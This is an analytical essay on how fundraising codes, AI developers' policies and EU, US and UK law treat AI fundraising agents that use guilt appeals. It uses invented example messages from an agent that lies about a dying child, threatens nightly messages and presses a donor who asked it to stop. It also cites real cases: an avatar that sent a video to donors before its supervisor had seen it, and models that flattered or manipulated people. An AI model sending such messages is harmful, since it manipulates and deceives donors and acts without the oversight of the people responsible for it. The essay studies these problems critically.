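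The government asked the Fundraising Standards Board, which handled complaints about fundraising at the time, to investigate. *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke’s case* (2016) examined why Cooke had felt overwhelmed, but not why she died. Her family told the board that charities were not responsible for her death, but that the number of appeals she received, particularly by post, had upset her.

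Of the 1,442 charities that gave evidence, 99 had her details, and she had donated to at least 88 of them. Mail from these charities rose from an estimated 119 items in 2000 to 466 a year at its peak. The board thought this was only about a sixth of everything she received. Twenty-four had passed her details on, and 70 had got them from another charity or a list broker. Only 14 consistently gave her a box to tick to stop the letters.

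Yet the average charity wrote to her fewer than six times a year. The board noted that no charity could have known how much mail she was getting in total. An inspector who read one charity's letters might have found nothing wrong.

The Institute accepted most of the board's recommendations. Charities had to offer a clear way to opt out and had to end a call when asked. In September 2015, a government-commissioned review recommended a new regulator (Berridge, 2015, *Government report recommends new fundraising regulator*). That body, the Fundraising Regulator, took over the code in July 2016.

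The Institute also deleted the phrase "reasonable persuasion" from the code, according to the Fundraising Standards Board. The phrase was back by 2019, when the code's rule on undue pressure began "While reasonable persuasion is allowed". The 2025 version removed it again, so the code no longer explicitly permits persuasion, though persuasion remains legitimate.

The present rule on frequency might not have protected Cooke, because each charity has to justify only its own messages. If 99 AI agents each wrote to someone every two months, with a good reason every time, that person would get nearly 600 messages a year. The regulator's Fundraising Preference Service lets people stop direct marketing, but they have to choose which charities to block.

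### Guidance on AI

In December 2025 the Fundraising Regulator added *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, which covers how to apply its code to AI. Under the guidance, a charity is responsible for whatever its AI produces, even if the tool makes something up. The charity should assess the risks before using any AI tool and involve its trustees, who govern it. Knowledge about AI shouldn't rest with just one or two trustees.

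The guidance recommends that charities publish a policy on how they use AI, and that they be more open the more likely donors are to be misled. It doesn't require every chatbot to announce that it is an AI. Sometimes the published policy will be enough, but it would hardly be enough for an agent that calls itself Sophie and talks about its weekend, since few people read a charity's policies before answering a text.

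Under the guidance, a person should check AI-written content for accuracy, fairness and legality before the charity uses it. Nobody can do this for each reply in a live chat, so charities should monitor and audit their chatbots and voicebots instead. At the Illinois Institute of Technology, an avatar called Scarlet texted a video to everyone in its portfolio before its supervisor had seen it. A British charity could find that hard to defend, because the video wasn't part of a live conversation and somebody could have watched it first.

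Emotional pressure isn't on the list of things to check, so a reviewer could confirm that a guilt appeal is accurate and legal, decide that it treats everyone equally, and approve it. To catch undue pressure, the reviewer would have to go back to the code's rules on it and decide what they mean.

In 2026 Winyard, the regulator's director of policy, called on people who sell AI tools or advise charities on them to refer to the regulator's AI guidance and build it into their own advice (*Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance*). Winyard acknowledges that the regulator may not regulate them. The regulator also takes no position on particular tools, provided that charities comply with the code. If a charity buys a pushy agent, the charity is therefore responsible for what the agent writes, but the company that designed it may not be bound by the guidance.

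### American codes

The code of ethics of the Association of Fundraising Professionals, the largest American body for fundraisers, requires members to keep their appeals accurate and forbids them to exploit a relationship with a donor for their own or their organisation's benefit. The association can expel members who break the code, but it has no such power over a charity whose staff never joined.

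The association also helped write the Donor Bill of Rights, a list of ten things donors can expect from a charity. They should get truthful answers to their questions and be able to take their names off lists the charity intends to share. They are also entitled to know whether the person asking is a volunteer, an employee or a hired solicitor. An AI agent is none of these, but a charity that takes this right seriously would surely tell people they are talking to software.

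Neither document mentions guilt or limits the number of requests. An agent that exploits a donor's affection might break the rule about relationships, but an accusing email from a stranger probably wouldn't. The British code is much more specific about how to ask for donations.

The American code is stricter about pay. It forbids members to take a percentage of what they raise, because commission gives fundraisers a personal reason to press too hard. Britain's 2019 code allowed commission only as a last resort, and the 2025 version asks charities to consider whether their way of paying fundraisers fits their values. Neither approach addresses the equivalent problem in an AI agent, because a charity can pay a flat fee for the software, as Blackbaud's customers reportedly do, and still instruct the agent to raise as much money as possible.

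### One chat under the British code

Suppose the river clinic raises money in Britain and its agent answers questions on its website. Daniel opens the chat at 8:30 one evening. He is interested but unsure, and agrees to continue by text if he has to leave. The clinic pays for treatment from a general fund and never turns a child away.

| What has just happened | What the agent writes | How the code applies |
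|---|---|---|
| Daniel opens the chat. | Hi, I'm Sophie from the river clinic! Can I tell you about our work? | **Unclear.** A caller must make clear that they will ask for money (8.3.3), but chats have no matching rule. The AI guidance points towards telling him that Sophie is an AI. |
| He asks what the clinic does. | We treat 200 children a week for malaria. Each treatment costs £10. Could you give £10? | **Allowed**, if the clinic has evidence for both figures (1.2.3). |
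| He says money is tight this month. | Sami is six. Will you give £10 to pay for his treatment? | **Forbidden.** The money goes into a general fund (1.2.1). If people could identify Sami, the clinic also needs permission (8.1.5). |
| He doesn't answer at once. | You know about these children now. Could you really give nothing? | **Unclear.** A collector on his doorstep would break rule 7.1.1. In a chat, the regulator would have to find undue pressure (1.1.2). |
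| He says he'll think about it. | Would £5 be easier? | **Unclear.** This is the fourth request, which would break the limit for a phone call (8.3.4). |
| He leaves. It is now 9.40 p.m. the next day. | Are you still there? The children are. | **Unclear.** A call this late would be forbidden unless he had asked for it (8.3.1). For a text, the clinic must justify its methods and frequency (8.1.1, 8.4.4). |
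| He asks the agent to stop. | Of course. Before I go, may I ask why? | **Forbidden.** The clinic must accept his request (1.1.2). |

The code gives clear answers about facts and about a plain request to stop. Three of the four unclear answers arise because the code has a definite rule for phone calls but none for chats. The glossary counts remote conversations as fundraising communications, so the general rules in section 8 cover the chat. But the limit of three requests appears only in the part about calls and voicemails.

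That limit would be harder to apply to an agent's text conversations than to phone calls. A call ends when someone hangs up, but a text conversation can pause for a week and then resume. If every pause starts a new conversation, an agent that returns once a day could make 90 requests in a 30-day month without exceeding three per conversation. If the whole thread counts as one conversation, a supporter who texts the clinic for years could receive only three requests. The clinic would also have to decide whether a "Donate" button that stays on the screen counts as a request.

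It isn't obvious whether a chat needs a stricter limit than a call. Daniel can close a window without saying no to anyone, so refusing is easier than on the phone. But a caller has to move on to somebody else, while the agent can wait for Daniel indefinitely and remember everything he said. For now, a charity can only ask whether the regulator would consider its agent unreasonably persistent.

Daniel's "I'll think about it" is also ambiguous. The 2019 code told fundraisers to stop when someone clearly indicated "by word or gesture" that they didn't want to continue. The 2025 code mentions only a request to end the interaction, which Daniel hasn't made. A considerate person would probably infer that he wants to stop, and would stop asking.

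His remark about money also matters because, under rule 5.2.3, charities must consider the needs of donors who may be in vulnerable circumstances, and fundraisers should be alert to signs that someone can't make an informed decision. Civil Society's *Code breached and money returned after donation taken from person with dementia* (2026) reports on a doorstep fundraiser who signed up a partially sighted person with dementia for regular lottery payments. The regulator concluded that the fundraiser should probably have noticed the donor's circumstances.

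A chat agent can't see a white cane or a confused expression, but it can notice that someone has asked the same question four times, or has donated twice today and seems to have forgotten. Being short of money for a month doesn't make Daniel incapable of deciding, but it is a good reason to stop asking him. The agent instead told him about a sick child.

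## What do AI developers' rules and the law forbid?

Lying to donors breaks almost every rule that applies to an AI fundraiser. Anthropic and OpenAI also forbid their models to manipulate people, even with true statements. The law rarely covers a truthful guilt appeal that leads someone to give a small amount, so a charity could break its AI supplier's rules without breaking the law.

### When Claude may appeal to emotion

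*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. It allows Claude to influence people with evidence and arguments, and by appealing to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". Claude may not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or biases. The document defines manipulation as influencing someone by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. This definition resembles the philosophers' bypassing account, but Anthropic avoids the version that would condemn every emotional appeal.

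If a woman promised the river clinic ten dollars and forgot, a reminder that makes her feel slightly guilty is accurate and relevant. The message "Your own children have never had to wait for medicine" is harder to judge. It's true of Ruth, and it might help her imagine what the clinic's patients go through. But the agent sends it at 11 p.m. because she gives more when reminded of her children late at night, which looks like exploiting a weakness.

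Askell and colleagues consider it a red flag for manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects they would be upset to find out. Ruth probably would be upset to learn why the message came at 11. The test works less well on "I will write every evening until you put that right", because the agent is open about what it is doing. Anthropic's separate warning against threats is more useful for that message.

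The honesty rules also forbid Claude from creating a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading hints. So the clinic's agent couldn't mention a real patient called Sami and then ask for "ten dollars for treatment" in a way that lets Ruth believe his treatment depends on her.

### What a charity can change

Anthropic uses the term "operator" for a business or charity that builds something with Claude. Claude should usually follow an operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. The clinic could name its agent Sophie, keep its instructions confidential and tell it not to promote other charities. But the clinic couldn't have Sophie claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

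Some protections for users are supposed to hold whatever the operator wants. One is that, by default, Claude should never psychologically manipulate users "against their own interests", for example by creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. The general rule against manipulation has no exception for harmless cases, so a charity shouldn't be able to justify manipulation by arguing that a ten-dollar gift doesn't harm anyone's interests, or that most donors are glad afterwards. But manipulation isn't among Anthropic's few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons, so much depends on the model's judgement.

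Daniel, who chose to start a chat on the clinic's website, also has clearer and firmer protections than Ruth, who got an email she hadn't asked for. Daniel is a user, and the list of protections that operators can't remove refers to users. Ruth isn't a user when she receives the email, and she may still not be one when she replies, because Askell and colleagues define users by their role in the conversation, and the clinic's software might pass her reply to Claude as a document to read. Claude should still be honest and considerate towards people it doesn't work for, as it should towards the other side in a negotiation, but it doesn't have to represent their interests.

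If the clinic's staff ask Claude to draft an appeal, the honesty rules mostly don't apply, because they cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts. Claude should instead weigh the harm the draft could do. Askell and colleagues generally consider harm Claude causes directly worse than harm someone else causes with its help. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody told it to take. An accusation that an agent thinks up and sends by itself therefore faces a stricter test than the same accusation in a draft a fundraiser requested.

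### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. The grammar leaves it unclear whether "targeted or scaled" also applies to manipulation. If an agent picked its donors individually and wrote to thousands of them, any manipulation would be both targeted and scaled.

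OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the latest version is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then its other instructions, then the developer's (here, the charity's) and finally the user's. A charity can change many of the defaults but can't remove a red line.

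Two of the new values apply to guilt appeals. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A midnight reminder with a ten-minute countdown weakens that ability. "Care" includes attending to the circumstances of people the model's actions affect, which would cover Ruth even though she isn't the user.

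OpenAI also has usage policies that bind its customers. The October 2025 version forbids them to use its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, last revised in December 2024, bans fraud and passing off AI content as solely human work in order to deceive. An honest guilt appeal breaks neither ban. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025, but that framework deals with models powerful enough to cause severe harm on a large scale rather than with pushy emails.

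| Developer | Main rule on manipulation | Can a charity remove it? | Does it protect people who aren't users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emotional appeals must be accurate and relevant | No | Yes, but users have firmer guarantees |
| OpenAI | No manipulation or undermining of autonomy | No | Yes |
| Google | No fraud or deceptive claims of human authorship | No | Yes, against deception |

Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models not to treat text in an email or on a web page as a command. This stops strangers from hijacking an agent by sending it instructions. It also means that when Ruth emails "Please stop writing to me", the agent may treat her request as information rather than an order. A considerate agent would stop anyway, but the clinic should instruct it to.

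### Do the models follow these rules?

AI models often don't follow their developers' rules. OpenAI acknowledges in the new version of its Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). *SpecEval* (2025), which studies the gap between such documents and models' behaviour, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's first full set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. Both projects cover behaviour in general, and neither tests fundraising.

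The Google DeepMind study comes closest to such a test. In it, people could donate to a campaign group after Gemini 3 Pro had argued with them about public policy. The model did not refuse to manipulate people when told to. It also appealed to guilt when it was given only a goal and told not to deceive anyone, though some of those appeals may have been fair.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to a guilt appeal in the AI Village's fundraiser, but it was writing to other AI agents, so the episode is weak evidence of how Claude treats people. A proper test would count how many of the models' accusations are unfair when they raise money with and without instructions to use guilt.

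### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI. The Act can apply to organisations outside the EU if people in the EU receive what their AI produces. Suppose a British clinic's AI agent asks Ruth, who lives in Dublin, for a donation. She gives £20 after the agent writes "Sami is six. He will die tonight because you said no", which is a lie. The ban applies only if the clinic's use of the agent meets all four parts of Article 5(1)(a)'s test.

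| Part of the test | What the Act requires | Ruth's £20 |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Met, because the agent deceived her |
| Distorted behaviour | The aim or effect of materially distorting what someone does, leading to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made | Probably met, since she had already refused |
| Impaired decision | An appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision | Probably met, because the claim that decided the matter was false |
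| Significant harm | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Almost certainly not met |

Losing twenty pounds is too small a harm for Ruth to count as significant under the Act. The Act's preamble describes significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on someone's physical or psychological health or finances. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people are and how harms add up. Ruth can easily spare the money, and she would get over having been fooled.

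It would also be hard to show that a truthful appeal meets the earlier parts of the test. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it is open about its aims and leaves people able to judge for themselves. It is also hard to prove that an appeal changed any one donor's behaviour. In the earlier example of a mailing to 1,000 people, about three-quarters of those who gave after the guilt appeal would have given anyway, and nobody could tell which ones.

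The ban could still apply to a fundraising agent that did more harm. If an agent found that a man with dementia gives £20 whenever it makes him feel guilty, and did so every night for three months, he would lose about £1,800, which might well be significant harm for someone on a small pension. Article 5(1)(b), which bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, would fit his case even better, though it also requires significant harm.

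A regulator might also try to add up small losses. If the agent lied to 100,000 people and took £20 from each, the losses would total £2 million. The Act does mention harm to groups, but it is an open question whether many trivial losses make one significant harm. The clinic could not escape just by showing that nobody had planned the lie, because the Act covers the effect of a technique as well as its objective. The Commission's guidelines also extend the ban to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 percent of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small organisations.

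The Act's disclosure duty is much easier to apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. The exception is when this is already obvious. For Daniel's chat, a clear line under Sophie's name would probably be enough. The duty falls on the system's provider, which may be a software company rather than the charity. It doesn't require anyone to disclose that the agent chose its words because they make people feel guilty.

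### The United States

American law gives charities unusually strong protection when they ask for money. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina law that limited professional fundraisers' fees and made them disclose, before asking for a gift, what share of past donations had reached charities. The Court struck down both provisions. It treated charitable appeals as fully protected speech because requests for money are hard to separate from information and argument about a cause. It also worried that people who heard the percentage first would hang up before the fundraiser could explain it.

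American courts would probably strike down a state ban on guilt appeals because it would regulate what charities may say. Britain's broadcast rule against implying that non-donors "lack proper feeling" would be very hard to defend there. An AI has no free speech rights of its own, but the clinic does, and it would argue that the agent's messages are the clinic's speech. That argument is stronger if the clinic chose or approved the words. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech, in an early ruling in a case against the company Character.AI.

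Fraud has no such protection. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who had allegedly misled donors about how much of their money would go to veterans. But the state had to show that the fundraisers knew their statements were false. If the clinic's agent invented Sami and nobody at the clinic noticed, it is unclear who would count as knowing that the story was false.

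States could probably require an AI fundraiser to identify itself. In a footnote to *Riley*, the Court said a state may make professional fundraisers disclose that they are professionals, and a rule about AI looks similar. A charity could object that about a third of American donors say they would be less likely to give if they knew a charity used AI, so this disclosure might end the conversation just as disclosing the percentages would have. The objection is fairly weak, because an AI can identify itself in four words without interfering with the rest of the appeal.

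Existing bot laws mostly do not cover charities. California's, in force since 2019, was written for bots that deceive people to sell something or influence a vote, and asking for a donation does neither. A law Maine passed in 2025 covers chatbots in trade and commerce, which may not include a simple gift.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts phone calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A charity therefore needs a person's consent before its AI agent calls their mobile phone. For home landlines, the commission lets non-profits make up to three such calls in 30 days without consent, if people can opt out. People can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges in these lawsuits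 don't have to follow the commission's reading of the Act, so a court could rule that AI voices don't count as artificial. These rules don't limit what the agent may say once someone has agreed to the call.

### The United Kingdom

British consumer law has the kind of rule that might restrain guilt appeals, but it applies mainly to sales. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair commercial practices took effect in April 2025, bans aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. It also bans telling consumers that a trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. This prohibits human sellers from making pleas similar to an AI agent's "They will shut me down if I miss my target".

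These rules protect people who are deciding whether to buy a product. Someone who gives the river clinic £20 gets nothing in return, so the rules probably don't cover the gift. They probably would apply if the clinic's agent were selling raffle tickets or Christmas cards. A charity can therefore put more pressure on a donor than on a customer without breaking consumer law, which leaves the fundraising code to limit that extra pressure.

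Lying to a donor can be a crime whatever the donor gets in return. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the Fraud Act 2006 covers anyone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money for themselves or someone else. As in America, prosecutors would struggle if the agent made up the story without any person knowing.

The rules on marketing calls and messages cover charities, because the data protection regulator counts fundraising as direct marketing. Under regulations from 2003, a charity may not use an automated system to play recorded marketing messages to people who haven't agreed to receive them. Parliament had recordings in mind, so the ban may not cover an AI agent that generates each sentence during the call. If it doesn't, the agent may fall under the looser rules for live calls, which a charity can make without consent unless the person has objected or registered with the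 Telephone Preference Service. Because it's unclear which rules apply, a cautious charity would get consent first.

Charities used to need consent before sending fundraising emails or texts to individuals. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets them write without consent to people who have supported them or shown an interest in their work, provided that every message offers an easy way to opt out. This makes it easier for an agent to keep writing to someone who gave once. But anyone has a legal right to make a charity stop using their personal data for direct marketing. Daniel exercises that right when he asks Sophie to stop, whatever Sophie's instructions are.

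## Should an AI agent face a stricter rule than a human fundraiser?

An AI agent should probably face a stricter rule than a human fundraiser, because it can press thousands of people at once and may know a great deal about each of them. But comparing rules for agents and humans requires first deciding whose interests fundraising should serve, and fundraisers disagree about that. MacQuillin (2022), in *Normative fundraising ethics*, counted 14 theories. The dispute about guilt is mostly among those who put the donor first, those who balance donors against beneficiaries, and those who want to do the most good overall.

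Suppose Nadia pledged the river clinic $10 a month for a year and stopped after four months, leaving $80 unpaid. The clinic's agent could send her either of these messages:

- **Reminder.** "You promised $10 a month for a year and stopped in April. Could you still keep that promise?"
- **Threat.** "You still haven't paid the $80 you promised. I will write every evening until you do."

Both messages are true. Suppose either would get Nadia to pay. The Reminder would work because she thinks she ought to keep her promise, while the Threat would work only because she wants the messages to stop.

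### Putting the donor first

Donors give away their own money and get little back except the experience of giving. A charity that makes this experience miserable treats them as a source of cash. MacQuillin and Sargeant (2018), in *Fundraising Ethics*, describe two versions of the donor-centred view. In one, charities put donors first because this raises more money in the long run; in the other, because it is right, even if it raises less. The American fundraiser Hank Rosso held a related view, that fundraising should add meaning to donors' lives. MacQuillin and Sargeant conclude that all of these views would rule out making people feel guilty.

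That seems too hasty for the Reminder, because Nadia may care about keeping her word and be glad that someone mentioned it. Asking can also benefit donors. *Identifying and addressing fundraising's overarching ethical questions through ethical theory* (Routley and Koshy, 2022) cites a study in which refusing made people feel worse, but those who gave gained more than the refusers lost. The Chicago door-to-door study estimated the opposite, so a donor-centred charity can't assume that asking does people good.

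The Threat is plainly wrong if donors' interests matter for their own sake. On the income version, those interests matter only because contented donors give more, so the Threat is wrong only if it loses money later. The irritated Dutch donors kept giving, which suggests that the income version protects donors less than its name implies.

Donors also don't always know what they want. Routley and Koshy cite anecdotal evidence that most people ask for newsletters by email but then ignore the emails and read the printed ones. A charity might reasonably go by what people do instead of what they say. But an agent that did this with Nadia could conclude that she likes nightly messages, because she paid after receiving them.

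### Balancing donors and beneficiaries

Ian MacQuillin, who runs the fundraising think tank Rogare, objects that donor-centred theories leave out the people charities exist to help. Nadia's $80 would pay for eight children's treatment, and those children have no say in how the clinic asks for it. *Do fundraisers have a duty to their beneficiaries?* (Koshy, 2019) compares a fundraiser to a barrister, who must put the client first but may not lie for them. A writer for UK Fundraising (2010) argued that beneficiaries' rights outweigh the public's wish not to be asked, but added that a right to ask doesn't give anyone a duty to donate.

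MacQuillin's own theory, rights-balancing, described in *Fundraising ethics* (2019), requires fundraisers to balance their duty to ask against donors' rights, so that neither donors nor beneficiaries suffer significant harm. MacQuillin and Sargeant think that, of the theories they discuss, only this one might permit a guilt appeal, and they suggest that an emergency might even require one. But they expect the balance to favour the donor in the vast majority of cases, and they deny that raising more money justifies whatever a charity does.

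The Reminder easily passes this test, but the Threat almost certainly fails because donors have a right not to face undue pressure. In the Fundraising Regulator's 2017 focus groups, members of the public said fundraisers apply undue pressure when they use someone's personal life to make them feel guilty, create obvious urgency or don't listen. MacQuillin and Sargeant reply that the public shouldn't decide alone what is unethical, since beneficiaries have interests too.

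The main weakness of rights-balancing is that nobody has said how much each side should weigh. Professional codes differ even on whether any pressure is acceptable. The British code forbids "undue" pressure, which implies that some is allowed, while an international statement published by the Association of Fundraising Professionals rules out pressure altogether. Routley and Koshy consider rights-balancing the most useful theory for fundraisers, but they point out that fundraisers have no widely available tool for measuring how strongly an appeal influences someone. An AI agent could measure how much money each wording raises, but a charity couldn't tell from that how much pressure is too much.

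### Doing the most good

A consequentialist judges an appeal by its effects on everyone, and a sick child has far more at stake than an annoyed reader. In the earlier example of a mailing to 1,000 people, the guilt appeal brought in about 35 extra gifts. At $10 each, those gifts would pay for 35 treatments. If the appeal caused ten cents' worth of discomfort to each of the 865 people who gave nothing, the total would be $86.50. Most people would accept that trade, and many would think it wrong to refuse.

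The same reasoning seems to support the Threat, since Nadia's unpleasant evenings matter less than eight children's health. To reject it, a consequentialist has to point to other harms. Nadia might never give again, or might tell her friends to avoid the clinic. Public trust might also fall. Routley and Koshy report that after the newspaper stories about Olive Cooke, average trust in British charities fell from 6.7 out of 10 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016. They caution that the stories may not have caused the fall, and cite a review in which trust accounted for only about 5 percent of the differences in people's giving.

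A better objection is that the clinic has other ways to raise the money. A consequentialist should compare the Threat with the best alternative, not with doing nothing, and the experiments provide little evidence that harsher appeals raise more. The Threat looks like a bad choice on present evidence, but new evidence could change that.

The kind of duty involved may also matter. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people towards one option. In *Nudging Charitable Giving*, Von Oldenburg-Ruehle, Engelen and Archer (2021) argue that charities may nudge people towards a strict duty even if this infringes their autonomy, and that nudging can be the best strategy when people have some freedom over how to help. Nadia's pledge looks like a strict duty, so this argument would let the clinic push her harder than it could push a stranger. It wouldn't obviously justify the Threat, which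 goes well beyond a nudge.

| View | Reminder | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Donor first, because it is right | Allowed if Nadia would want it | Forbidden |
| Donor first, for long-term income | Allowed if it doesn't drive her away | Forbidden only if it loses money later |
| Balancing rights | Allowed | Almost always forbidden |
| Most good overall | Allowed | Forbidden if a gentler method would do as well |

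### Thousands of conversations at once

None of these views treats an AI differently from a human in principle, so the case for a stricter rule has to come from what agents do in practice. Scale is the best place to start. Suppose 20,000 people have stopped paying a pledge, 2,000 of them because they lost their jobs. An agent that sends everyone the Reminder asks those 2,000 people why they broke a promise they can't afford to keep. A human caller might make the same mistake with the first few, then hear the embarrassment in their voices and change the question.

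A thousand copies of an AI agent tend to make the same mistake, whereas human fundraisers make different ones. Hilborn Charity eNews's extract from Rogare's 2024 report on AI warns that automation could worsen excessive requests and intrusive tactics.

On the other hand, a charity can record everything an agent writes and correct every copy overnight. It can also test the agent on invented donors before it contacts real ones. Few doorstep conversations leave any record, and retraining a thousand canvassers takes months. For a charity that checks its agent properly, this is a strong argument against a stricter rule.

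A reviewer who reads only a sample of an agent's conversations can miss rare but serious failures. Suppose the agent holds 100,000 conversations and says something cruel in one out of every thousand. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has a 37 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, although 100 donors received a cruel message. Reading 3,000 cuts that chance to 5 percent. The reviewer must also be able to recognise an unfair appeal. In Hilborn Charity eNews' *Research Agenda Explores Ethical Implications of Using AI in Fundraising*, Cherian Koshy, who led Rogare's project, doubts that enough fundraisers have the ethical and technical knowledge to supervise AI. Good records therefore justify a lighter rule only if skilled people read enough of them.

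### An agent that never gets tired

In *Counterfeit Generosity*, Nathan Chappell, who has spent twenty years in fundraising, also worries that an autonomous fundraiser doesn't get tired, have off days or hesitate awkwardly before asking. Chappell is chief AI officer at Virtuous, a software company whose product sends each AI-drafted email to a human for approval. A strict rule on autonomous fundraisers would hurt some of his competitors, but this doesn't make his arguments wrong.

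Human fundraisers get tired and embarrassed, which protects donors in a way that no fundraising code mentions. A caller who has heard "no" three times usually wants to get off the phone. An AI agent without such feelings will continue until something in its design or instructions stops it.

But human fundraisers often overcome their embarrassment, especially when they have targets to meet. Humans sent Olive Cooke hundreds of letters, and a human signed up a donor with dementia on the doorstep. An agent can follow a limit of two requests perfectly, even when donations are low. Because agents don't feel embarrassment, they should have exact limits where humans can sometimes rely on manners, but that doesn't justify banning them from mentioning a broken promise.

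### What the agent knows

Chappell imagines a warm-voiced caller who remembers that your last gift was in honour of your mother. An agent could use that memory to thank you, or to suggest that your mother would be disappointed if you stopped giving. Human fundraisers have always researched rich donors, but they had no time to study everyone who gave ten dollars, as an agent could.

Agents may also make better use of what they know about a person. Chappell cites a 2025 experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4, given a few facts such as its opponent's age and politics, had 81 percent higher odds than human debaters of shifting people towards its side. Humans who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't. The experiment involved debates, not donations, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

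An agent can also use what it knows about donors to protect them. If it knows Nadia has lost her job, it can leave her alone, and if it knows a donor's mother died last week, it can wait. The clinic could let its agent use private details to leave someone out or soften a message, but not to choose what would make them feel guilty. This rule would keep most of the benefit, and it would be sensible for human fundraisers too.

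### Can donors judge its sincerity?

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) argues that voters can take a human campaigner's call as a sign of real conviction, even if the call is also strategic, and that using a machine disrupts this. Fundraising raises a similar problem. A donor who hears "I think you could do more" from a volunteer can ask why the volunteer cares and judge the answer, but the donor learns very little from an agent's answer, even a moving one.

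Professional canvassers also read from scripts, and may work for a different charity next month. Sincerity matters less when the agent simply gives facts. In 2026 Ben Cohen, who was running the London Marathon for charity, created an AI fundraiser called Zosia to raise £2,000 for Dogs for Good. According to UK Fundraising's *AI and fundraising* (2026), Zosia described itself as "a machine with no face". Donors can judge whether the charity trains dogs well without knowing whether Zosia cares about them.

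Doubts about sincerity therefore support a narrow restriction. An agent shouldn't tell a donor it is disappointed in them, because it would be appealing to a feeling the donor can't check. It can still say that Nadia made a promise.

### Charities that feel they have no choice

Charities testing autonomous fundraisers have privately told Chappell "we have to", because they have too many possible donors for their staff. The law firm Mills & Reeve, summarising Rogare's report, also warns of problems when charities adopt AI too quickly for fear of falling behind. If one large charity's agent presses donors hard and raises more money, smaller charities may copy it even if their staff dislike the tactic.

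Hilborn Charity eNews' *Ethical Issues Resulting from Using AI in Fundraising* says AI could help small charities produce good appeals quickly and cheaply, although richer charities may adopt it sooner. A strict rule for AI alone could widen the gap between small and large charities, because a large charity could pay human callers to keep pressing donors, while a small one that could afford only an agent would have to stop.

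Competition is therefore a reason to limit pressure from all fundraisers, human or AI. It is also a bigger obstacle to sending fewer messages than to using less guilt. If harsher appeals don't raise more money, a small charity loses little by avoiding them, even if its rivals don't, but it may lose a good deal by writing to far fewer people.

### What a ban would cost beneficiaries

A ban on guilt appeals could cost beneficiaries money, especially if regulators extended it to all moral or emotional appeals. In an experiment with 1,662 people, reported in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges*, a moral prompt raised donations to two humanitarian organisations by about 44 percent, though the sums were only a few cents. Balafoutas and Rezaei (2022), in *Moral suasion and charitable giving*, found that arguments about consequences or duty led more people to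 donate, while simply telling them to donate didn't help.

Neither result shows that people gave because they felt guilty. They suggest that an agent can make a moral case without accusing anyone, so a narrow ban on guilt appeals might not reduce donations much. But a nervous charity or a crude filter might remove the moral argument along with the accusation. MacQuillin warns of a similar problem with pictures, saying that Oxfam raised much less when it used more "dignified" images of the people it helps.

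Even a narrow ban could prevent many gifts if agents send enough messages. At the mailing example's rate of 35 extra gifts per 1,000 messages, a ban would mean 35,000 fewer gifts per million messages. That rate is a high estimate, but supporters of a ban should be willing to defend it even if the rate is accurate.

### Four possible rules

These arguments could lead a regulator, or a charity, to adopt any of four rules:

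- **No guilt.** The agent may never try to make anyone feel guilty.
- **Fitting guilt.** The agent may appeal to guilt only if what it says is true and it has good evidence that this donor has failed, or would fail, in a real duty.
- **Open guilt.** The agent may appeal to guilt only if it says that it is an AI trying to persuade the donor, and offers a one-click way to refuse all further requests.
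- **Human rule.** The agent must follow the same rule as the charity's human fundraisers.

Nadia's Reminder is one test of these rules. The others are a cold email and a long chat.

Omar has never heard of the river clinic. The clinic's AI agent emails him: "Most people who read this could pay for a child's treatment tonight and won't. Will you be one of them?" The agent has no information about his income or what he gives elsewhere.

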